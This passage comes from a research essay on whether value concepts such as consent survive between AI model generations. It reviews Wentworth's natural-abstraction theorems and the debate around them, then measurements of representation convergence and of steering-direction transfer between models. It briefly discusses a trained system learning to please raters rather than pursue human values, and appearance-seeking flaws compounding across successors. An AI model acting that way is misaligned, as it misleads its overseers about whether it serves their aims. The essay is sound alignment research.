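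Wentworth's yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), describes a case in which better predictors should agree. Molecules in a box collide chaotically, and each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. Before long, the only initial information that still helps with prediction is the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, which stay constant. A superintelligence that could not measure the molecules perfectly would eventually make the same forecast as a competent physicist. Nate Soares, who reviewed Wentworth's work, describes a plateau between that forecast and a perfect simulation, where extra intelligence brings no improvement.

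For a gas, then, we should expect any sufficiently good predictors to agree. It is much less clear that predictions about people have a ceiling like this, or that present AI systems are near it. A successor might keep getting better for a long time at predicting which patients will later regret signing.

The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's program, shows that this choice can determine which information is redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If an observer records their two positions, either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could equally well record the midpoint and the distance between them. The midpoint reveals the side but the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant, although the new description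 contains the same information.

Wentworth replied that physics favors one way of dividing things up, because objects mostly affect what is near them, and variables that blend the states of five distant places make little sense. A reviewer answered that physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from it. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem leaves this open and assumes that the agents can agree on some division. Two AI generations that read the same hospital records probably would agree, but it is less obvious that a system that reads records would agree with a successor that watches the wards through cameras.

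### A concept the successor has but doesn't use

A successor can meet the theorem's conditions without using the old concept. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the extreme example of a model that simulates people molecule by molecule. It can predict anything those people would do, so it contains all the information about their values, just as the people themselves do. But no part of the model represents their values. Anyone who wanted a machine to pursue those values would still have to specify an enormously complicated function of the molecules.

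The same difficulty applies to trees in a molecular model of a forest, but neural networks of many designs represent trees simply, with a single neuron or a single direction in their activity. Wentworth attributes this to networks' limited capacity to pass information along. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained only to predict would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

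Wentworth was much less hopeful that a system would act on human values than that it would represent them. In his scenario, developers train the predictive network further on data about what people want. Such data is always a proxy. For example, it might record which answers people praised rather than which answers helped them. If the data is noisy enough, the system may do best by falling back on the model of human values it already has, but with cleaner data it may learn how people collected the data and aim to please the raters. The data therefore has to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal the process behind it, and Wentworth admits that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of success if the system does represent human values. He put the whole path at about 10 percent, and perhaps half that in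 the long run.

These are one person's guesses from six years ago, but his reasoning about the long run concerns successors directly. Wentworth thought it plausible that flaws would grow from one generation to the next. A system that tries to appear to do what people want would design a successor that is better at appearing to. A system that pursues a basically correct model of human values would have no such tendency, though it could still make honest mistakes, and nobody would know for sure which kind of system they had.

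The theorem does not prevent this sort of accumulation. It limits how far generation 20's concepts can stray from generation 0's, but each generation still gets its goals through training that the older systems help to run, and later generations inherit any error made in that training.

### Finding the function

Even if the old concept is a function of the successor's latents, somebody has to find that function. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. A one-way permutation, for example, is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. Its output completely determines the original message, leaving zero bits of uncertainty, yet a reader has no practical way to recover the message from it. A successor's latents could determine the old concept of harm in the same way, with no practical way for anyone to extract it.

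Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism in 2023 and said it was the main thing he was working on. *The Plan* still lists the problem as unsolved. His theory covers what information a system has to pass along, but explains much less about how the system will represent it.

A successor has no obvious reason to encrypt its concepts, and the way people learn words gives some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to rule out all the other possible meanings, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. If a successor's plausible concepts are similarly limited, generation 0 could identify the right one by example. Each yes-or-no example can at best halve the candidates, so twenty could pick out one concept from a million.

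Those twenty would have to be very well chosen. If two candidates differ in one case out of a hundred, as the signature and the later account do, it takes about 300 random cases to have a 95 percent chance of including one where they differ. Generation 0 also has to give the right answer on that case.

### Which value-relevant concepts would pass

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why values depend on latents. He argues that people mostly care about things they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. They also care about the real state of those things, so someone who wants strangers to be happy would not be satisfied with cheerful reports alone. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in the news, but they miss a genocide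 that the pictures don't show, so the system concludes that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

It would be better for the system to aim at the real things that people care about, but some people care about things like the happiness of ghosts. That value has a clear meaning within their model of the world, but in a world without ghosts it refers to nothing. A system that plans with the believer's model will predict badly, and one that plans with a better model may have nothing to apply the value to. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to a given latent variable, and a solution has to allow for the possibility that nothing does.

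Natural latents solve the problem for the concepts that qualify, but to survive, a concept needs to meet only the redundancy condition, not the mediation condition. The theorem's limit includes generation 0's redundancy errors but not its mediation error. Take the concept of a person, with someone's face and voice as the observables. Being a person doesn't fully explain how her face relates to her voice, because her age and sex also link them. But her face or voice alone is normally enough to show that she is a person, so any successor that explains the link must have a latent that determines whether she is one. Mediation mainly affects whether a successor with limited room is likely to represent the concept separately.

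Wentworth and Lorell calculated errors for coin flips, not for concepts like person or consent, so the table below gives informal judgments in every row except the one on temperature.

| Concept | Two observables | Does either one reveal it? | Does it explain how they are related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Distant chunks of a gas | Yes, very precisely | Yes, at equilibrium |
| Person | Face and voice | Nearly always | Partly, along with age and sex |
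| Pain | Behavior at the time and a later report | Often, but not in infants or stoics | Partly, along with temperament |
| Consent | The conversation before signing and a later account | In clear cases | Partly, along with memory and mood |
| Fairness | Two people's verdicts on how to divide something | In flagrant cases | Hardly, since upbringing explains much of the agreement |

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the literature has too few examples like these and too much hand-waving about how the mathematics applies to different kinds of concept. A commenter doubted whether even "chair" is natural. Stools, recliners and airplane seats belong together because one person can sit on them, which is a different sort of unity from the one dogs have.

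The judgments in the table also depend on the choice of observables. Nobody can recognize a dog from a single atom, and Wentworth accepts that the strict redundancy condition is wrong for most everyday concepts. He would like to require only that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the dog's atoms be enough to recognize it, but the obvious way to formalize this fails. Larger pieces such as a face and a voice work well as observables for most persons, but they fail for patients with brain death and for chatbots with human voices, which are the cases people argue about.

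Pain is a difficult case because it may leave no outward sign, as when a patient is awake during surgery but paralyzed by a drug. Wentworth's general answer about hidden properties is that the insides of things are correlated over time, and that people can have concepts of things they haven't yet observed. For example, biologists had the concept of a tree species' DNA sequence well before they could read one. Pain might similarly be natural over the states of a patient's brain from one moment to the next. But the theorem can't settle whether this brain state is what people meant by pain, so someone would still have to decide that.

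Fairness looks the least promising. Two neighbors will agree that it is unfair for one child to take the whole cake, but they may disagree about whether the child who baked it should get a bigger slice, so only the coarse concept of fairness is redundant between them.

Wentworth and Lorell address social conventions, using laws as their example. People invent laws and can change them, but since police, courts and citizens mostly agree on what the laws are, an alien that modeled them would need a latent for the law. By the same argument, "what this town considers fair" could be quite a natural concept. But a successor that had this concept would know a fact about the town. People who value fairness don't usually mean whatever their neighbors currently approve of, and some of them want to change their neighbors' minds.

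### The dispute over human values

Yudkowsky has argued that AI systems think in utterly alien terms. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth interprets this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and considers what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the AI system. The system couldn't follow instructions as people meant them, and if it cared about keeping humans around, its concept of "humans" would differ from ours. Successors' ontologies would become even more alien as they became more powerful. Wentworth thinks a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

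One commenter replied that a system with a wholly alien ontology couldn't understand human science books either, and would have to rediscover everything by slow experiment. That is a good argument against complete failure, but a system could understand physics textbooks and still have a different concept of consent from ours.

In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to share only some human concepts. He expects them to share many concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, fewer about possible actions, and fewest of those he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on effort, and an AI system may have nothing like effort. He considers human values heavily reflective. Commenters pointed out that many of the things people want for their own sake, such as being delighted or having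 some control over their future, concern their own minds.

But a successor also has to predict human minds. One commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer. Similarly, a system that predicts people's fumbling attempts to say what they value might do better with a clear version of what they are trying to say.

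Wentworth made a related point when he answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident, and he expected an AI system to use it very differently from people. He also thought the first things he would want from a powerful AI system, mostly science and engineering, wouldn't require many such concepts.

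If so, a successor would have the concept of fairness as part of its model of people, just as it has the concept of "what this town considers fair". Someone would still have to make the successor act on it. On this point the two men disagree less than one would think from the 99 percent. Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether training can reliably direct a system toward an intended goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that he puts his hopes in other methods, such as finding a concept inside a system and redirecting the system's planning toward it.

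Soares shares Wentworth's aim but was disappointed by the mathematics. After questioning Wentworth about an earlier theorem, he found that it held only for infinitely many variables, although the world contains only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly complained that the theorems described what survives at infinite distance. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. The 2025 theorem largely fills it, because it needs only two observables and gives its errors in bits.

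Soares's other objection still stands. He thought the mathematics assumed that small, convenient summaries exist, when it needed to explain why they exist so often. He also guesses that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives will determine which of them it pays attention to. The 2025 theorem is compatible with that guess, because it requires a successor's latents to determine the old concept, but the successor might pay no attention to it. Chan, Lang and Jenner also observed that no theorem showed that different minds would come to use the same abstractions. Wentworth basically agreed, and admitted he had been overexcited when he wrote that a related claim was nearly proven.

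He has also become more careful in his claims about values. He later explained that his 70 percent estimate was about the inputs to human values, the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. A successor might therefore share its predecessor's concepts of person and pain but weigh them differently. A commenter on *The Plan* goes further, arguing that love, humor and probably consciousness are less natural for AI systems than for people. The commenter adds that how people's values would develop as they grew wiser depends on how human minds work, so a system built differently could start with the same values and develop them differently.

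*The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold, arguably the only rigorous one so far, and reports that Wentworth and Lorell are now looking for the next. One of their two approaches is to train neural networks of different designs on real-world data and look for internal structures they share. Wentworth considers this the less developed approach.

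## Measurements of whether models' internal representations converge

Researchers measure how similar two networks' representations are by giving both networks the same inputs. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, a list of numbers often several thousand long. Researchers compare which inputs have similar lists in each network. They can't compare the two networks' lists entry by entry, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other.

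### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what people see is only a shadow of an ideal reality. The hypothesis resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but is stronger, because it covers the similarity between every pair of inputs and not only high-level concepts.

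To measure how similar two networks' representations are, they listed each input's nearest neighbors in both networks and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. A score of 1 means the lists are always identical. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models differed more from one another.

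Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The score was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that matched between the two models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models. But the scores only reached 0.16, or fewer than two neighbors in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

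"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The paper also proves a result for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Suppose a learner sets the similarity of two events to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. If rain and umbrellas occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In this world, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only descriptions end up with the same similarities.

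The proof needs that one-to-one match, and the paper's own counterexamples show how easily it fails. Words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", which expresses a value, in a picture. Huh and colleagues suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### Agreement that arises by chance

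Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. The problem mostly affects global scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute CKA, researchers make a table for each network showing how similar it represents each pair of inputs as being, then measure how well the two tables match.

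One source of false agreement is a network's width, *d*, the length of its lists. Long lists of random numbers are nearly always almost unrelated to each other, so two very wide random networks give nearly the same table, with large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. With *n* inputs, the chance score grows roughly as *d*/*n* until it nears 1. For pure noise and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.16 if both networks have a width of 192 and about 0.89 if both have a width of 8,192, which is roughly the range of widths in the study. Activity in a real network is less spread out than noise, so its chance scores are lower, but they still rise with width. The nearest-neighbor score hardly has this problem, because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, where *k* is the number of neighbors.

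Depth causes a similar error. Researchers don't know beforehand which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper networks even if the scores reflect only chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct both errors by shuffling the captions, so that each picture is paired with a caption from a different picture. Any remaining agreement is due to chance. They repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, on many shuffled copies. They then rescale the scores so that the score only 5 percent of the copies exceed becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1.

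Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 204 combinations of a language model with a vision model. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still moderate, but CKA no longer rose steadily with model size. The nearest-neighbor score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbors, but not about how close those neighbors were. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

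The correction may go too far, however. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the chance level of CKA varies by layer and is highest where activity spreads over the most dimensions. The highest shuffled score will tend to come from such a layer, even if the best real match is in a layer with a lower chance level. If the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, subtracting it can reverse a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

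### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that depend on them, so two things changed at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by measuring both local and global agreement, each with and without taking distances into account.

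Their local measure is the nearest-neighbor score. Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items together. A tree over 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. To account for distances, they gave a shared neighbor or link less credit the more its length differed between the models. The credit is *e* raised to the power −|log of the ratio of the two lengths|/τ, where τ sets how strict the measure is.

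They used the Wikipedia pairs again, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which also makes 204 combinations. When they ignored distances, every combination agreed more than chance on both measures, and agreement generally rose with model size. The two scores ranked the 204 combinations in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Counting distances changed the picture:

| Strictness | Credit if lengths differ by 10 percent | Local agreement left | Global agreement left |
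|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall comes from the formula, which gives less credit for any mismatch as the test gets stricter. The last row requires agreement to within about 1 percent, which is a very strict standard for a picture and its caption. The trend with model size is better evidence. It flattened as the test became stricter, so larger models were no longer much closer to each other than smaller ones were. You et al. found the same pattern with another definition of distance and in 143 combinations of video and text models.

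Their evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the vision and language models they studied, such links made up about 88 percent of those the two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the local score, which probably explains much of the 0.968. The remaining shared links outnumbered what chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

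Shi and colleagues also offer a reason why distances might not converge. They consider two idealized learners that see the same kind of data but have different training objectives. With enough data, if one learner puts two items at a squared distance *D*, the other puts them at 2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a constant. The second learner ranks all distances in the same order as the first but compresses the long ones. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so a fourfold difference shrinks to about twofold. The mismatch comes from the difference in objectives, so more data doesn't remove it. This is only a possible explanation, because several of their predictions failed in some trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

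If it is right, a successor with a new training objective might keep its predecessor's ordering of cases but change the distances between them. If an overseer classifies a case as harmful whenever it lies within a certain distance of known examples of harm, the same cutoff would include different cases in the successor. The overseer could fix the rule by resetting the cutoff using cases with known answers, but only if the ordering had survived.

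### How fine the agreement goes

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about one percent of the collection, which is a loose test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that in so small a collection, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. In its example of a photograph of a car, the vision model searching a larger collection finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two neighbors don't match even though both are sensible.

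Koepke and colleagues kept the ten-neighbor test and enlarged the collection. The score between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept much higher scores as the collection grew, between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the neighborhood to one percent of the collection, the score between vision and language was stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues agree that much of the drop could come from the smaller neighborhoods, which test agreement over shorter distances.

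Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones no longer moved closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests improved. This may be partly because Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about the picture. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 21 language models on several sets of captions. On long, detailed descriptions written by people, a language model's agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance, on another set of short captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics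 test. More capable language models seem to agree more with vision models, but the trend depends on what the inputs contain and which abilities are tested.

Even with good captions, vision and language models scored only a little above 0.3, while models of the same kind scored around 0.5. The 0.5 figure is more relevant to the inductive argument, because a language model's successor is usually another language model. Koepke and colleagues also compared how language models from different families ranked the similarity of long picture descriptions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Two models' rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, so language models can match on fine distinctions as well as broad ones. A successor that learned mostly from cameras or laboratory instruments would be closer to the case of vision and language, where the fine distinctions didn't match.

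### Individual features

Similarity scores cover whole representations, but a value-relevant concept is presumably a small part of one. Researchers usually look for such parts with a sparse autoencoder, which Kirchner used in his experiments on condensation. It is a small extra network trained to rebuild a model's activity at some layer from a large dictionary of features, of which only a few may be active at once. Each feature adds its own pattern of activity and is meant to be a meaningful piece of the whole. Researchers adopted the method because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One might respond to the word "average", another to comparisons such as "larger than".

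Researchers normally fit a separate dictionary of features to each model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) fitted a single dictionary to four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own mapping into and out of the dictionary, but all four share the same features. The shared dictionary accounted for 80.3 percent of the variation in the models' activity on average, compared with 83.1 percent for dictionaries fitted separately to each model. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on a piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. For 88 of the 90 features the researchers examined, a single label, written without knowing which model it was for, fitted all four models.

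Ognev and colleagues also looked for features that represented particular high-level concepts. Most candidates failed the researchers' checks, often because a feature tracked a topic that tended to accompany the concept. The few that passed included features for positive and for negative evaluation, which are about as close as the study came to examining values.

Training explains part of this agreement, because it rewards the dictionary when one model's features can rebuild another model's activity. To address this, the researchers froze the dictionary and attached a model that had not been used to train it. The frozen dictionary did 97 percent as well on one such model, Qwen3.5-2B, as that model's own dictionary did, even though Qwen3.5-2B has a noticeably different internal design. The theorem on natural latents does not show how to find a translation, but here training found a usable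 one for most of the activity, given many texts that both models had read. The remaining few percent could be noise or could include concepts that only one model has.

The models used the shared features somewhat differently. Scores for how a feature related to a model's inputs and outputs correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues call this partial functional alignment. So even a feature that two generations share may affect their decisions differently.

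Separately made dictionaries agree much less. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that dictionaries for the same data differ substantially if only the random starting point changes. Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, making dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B from 5, 25 and 50 million words or word fragments. They counted a feature as recovered only if it closely matched a feature in a dictionary made from 500 million. In one common type of dictionary, the share recovered was 2 percent with 5 million, 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. In another type, it rose from 28 to 47 percent.

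All of these dictionaries rebuilt the model's activity nearly as well as the largest one. So two dictionaries can describe the same network about equally well with mostly different features. In one case, the best match for a feature about medical topics was a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

This makes single features a poor test of whether a concept has survived. If researchers find a feature for consent in generation 0 but not in generation 1, a second dictionary for generation 0 might lack it too. Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features tend to fall into groups, and that the space each group covers recurs across dictionaries. This resembles Eisenstat's result that bundles of concepts can match when single concepts don't, and it suggests comparing groups of features between generations.

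### Agreement about the world or about the data

Models might agree because the world is structured in a certain way or because they learned from the same material, and these measurements can't distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters because the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement even between minds that learn from different data. Nearly all the models in these studies learned from text and pictures that people made, mostly from the internet. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement between vision and language models is what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could push models toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

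*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations, whether or not that is the structure of reality. It also warns that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations.

Some evidence suggests that models' representations can agree even when their training data differ. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who used a simple learned layer to connect a vision model trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places. The combined network still worked well. But people took both sets of photographs, and they photograph what interests them, from about head height and in daylight. A better test would compare models trained on data from entirely different sources, such as one trained on human writing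 and one trained only on instrument readings.

For successors that keep learning from human writing, the reason their representations agree may not matter much. People often write about persons, harm and consent, so a model that predicts their writing well will probably represent these concepts somehow. The reason matters when developers change the data, since a successor might learn largely from simulations, its own experiments or text written by other AI systems. Agreement should survive that change if it came from the structure of the world. But if it came from human writing, concepts like consent could be among the first to drift, because a simulation of chemistry or traffic may contain little that requires them.

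These studies also use inputs far removed from moral cases, mostly pictures, captions, video clips and ordinary web text. A good score on captions about dogs and cars gives only indirect evidence about consent. Two reports from the hospital archive describe the same form, ward and signature, but one patient was alert and the other heavily sedated. Any competent pair of models will place both reports among hospital records and far from recipes, and a score like those of 2024 would count that as agreement. The consent rule depends on whether the sedated patient's report lies nearer to valid agreements or to forged ones, and vision and language models agreed least on this kind of difference in distance between close neighbors.

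## Experiments on carrying value concepts from one model to another

Researchers can test a single concept, rather than compare models' whole representations, by taking it from one model and using it in another. They can also compare models' verdicts, or give several models the same written principles. These methods correspond to the internal concept, the verdicts and the wording, any of which the hospital might want to preserve in its consent rule.

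### Moving a concept between models

Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in a model's internal activity. To find that direction, researchers give the model two sets of texts, such as true statements and false ones, average its activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can then probe for the concept in a new text by measuring how far the model's activity lies along the direction. They can also steer the model's output toward the concept by adding the direction to its activity while it writes.

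The positions in two models' lists of numbers don't correspond, so researchers have to translate a direction before using it in another model. They give both models the same texts and fit a linear map, a table of weights that predicts the second model's activity from the first's. They then apply the map to the direction. The map serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, but researchers fit it to examples, whereas de Blanc derives φ from the models' structure.

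In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. They used it to carry over directions for writing in capitals, writing in French and mentioning dogs. Steered toward dogs, the larger model finished an unrelated sentence with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" They also tested carried-over directions on multiple-choice questions about a model's dispositions, such as whether it would say that being secretive helps it pursue its goals better. On most of these, the carried-over direction shifted the larger model's answers much as the larger model's own direction did.

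The two Gemma models had similar designs and training data, and split text into tokens the same way. Bello and colleagues did not know whether a very small model could steer one with 70 billion parameters, or whether directions would carry over between model families.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested both. (This is Marcus Armstrong, not the Stuart Armstrong who works on concept extrapolation.) They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried directions between all 110 ordered pairs. One direction picked out correct answers, one picked out positive reviews, and one made a model decline requests. They scored the result as a recovery rate:

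recovery = (effect of the carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of the model's own direction − effect of none)

If a model chooses the right answer 50 percent of the time unaided, 80 percent with its own direction and 74 percent with a carried one, the recovery is 80 percent. The results depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map:

| Texts used to fit the map | Recovery, school science questions | Recovery, questions that invite misconceptions | Accuracy, sentiment of reviews |
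|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar material from other sources | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus material of the concept's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

A negative recovery means that the model did worse with the carried direction than without it. For sentiment, chance is 50 percent, and the models' own directions scored 89.5 percent on average. The direction for declining requests followed the same pattern, with recovery rising from 54 to 102 percent. The difference in size between the models hardly mattered. When the map was built from suitable texts, a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked as well in a model with 70 billion as the larger model's own direction.

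The science questions show which texts are suitable for fitting the map. The ordinary questions included 600 from the same collection, but the map fitted on them still transferred the concept poorly. The concept's direction depends on the model's activity after it has processed a question together with a possible answer, and the map had been fitted only on questions without answers.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score, *c*, between 0 and 1. Roughly, it is the share of a direction's length that lies where the map's texts vary. They proved that if the two models correspond linearly on those texts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

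sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − *c*²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.995 keeps the angle below about 6 degrees, and a coverage of 0.8 allows up to 37. In the tests of declining requests, recovery averaged 99 percent when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4 percent when it was below 0.8.

Suppose the hospital's developers want to find generation 0's concept of consent inside generation 1. They fit a map on thousands of ordinary records, all from alert patients who understood what they signed. Because signing and understanding always occur together in these records, the map loses the part of the consent direction that distinguishes them. The mapped direction in generation 1 then mostly tracks whether a patient signed. The coverage score would reveal this loss without labels from generation 1, but only if the developers built the original direction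 from cases that separate signing from understanding, such as sedated patients who signed.

Poor coverage may explain some earlier failures. Armstrong and colleagues found that a map fitted on one subject and tested on another usually predicted activity worse than guessing the average. They also cite a study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behavior, carried over from another model, changed what models did, but random directions changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes Agarwal's experiment on 20 ordered pairs of models. Directions carried over from another model had an effect 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the models' own directions and 65.7 percent for a baseline, but the advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. Armstrong's team avoided this problem by also testing random directions,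 which recovered almost nothing.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a rotation was enough to translate certain vectors between the later layers of language models of similar size from different families. Each vector makes a model more likely to say a particular word, and after translation it favored the intended word over 2,499 others 96.9 to 99.5 percent of the time. Since a rotation changes no lengths or angles, the models must arrange these vectors in nearly the same way. That is closer agreement than the studies of pictures and captions found, though it concerns ordinary words and not the finer distinctions within a category.

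### Recognizing a concept and acting on it

A successor could recognize consent as its predecessor did and still act on it differently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested how far recognizing a concept and acting on it can diverge, using three models from different families with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Within a single model, the direction that best detected truthfulness was poor for steering, changing the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the plain difference of averages did when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

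They then carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the models. Carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe scores 0.90 and chance is 0.5, the carried probe keeps about 85 percent. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

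Sadeghi and Becker treat this result only as a tendency. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand. They had also fitted their maps on neutral text, and the maps predicted activity less well on the texts about truth and sentiment, so the maps may have caused some of the loss. Still, the result fits what Ognev and colleagues found with their shared dictionary, that models used the same features somewhat differently. Confirming that a successor detects consent correctly would tell an overseer less than they might think about how it will treat patients.

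The same researchers also tested a concept that refers to the model itself: whether it can answer a question. The models agreed only moderately about which questions they couldn't answer, as one would expect, since they know different things. Yet a probe carried from one model to another kept 89 to 96 percent of its performance above chance. This is a small piece of evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind using them will be the least shared. However, the three language models tested were rather similar, and the probe mainly separated questions a model would decline from those it would get right.

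Little of this work deals with moral concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for directions corresponding to the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory in which one category contrasts respect for authority with subversion. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters both had distinct directions for the categories, along with a shared component for whether a text was morally charged. Directions found in plain statements mostly still worked on stories about dilemmas, but least well for authority. The study compared how the directions were arranged in each model, but it did not move a moral direction from the smaller model to the larger one and test it there.

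### Whether the receiving model had a different concept

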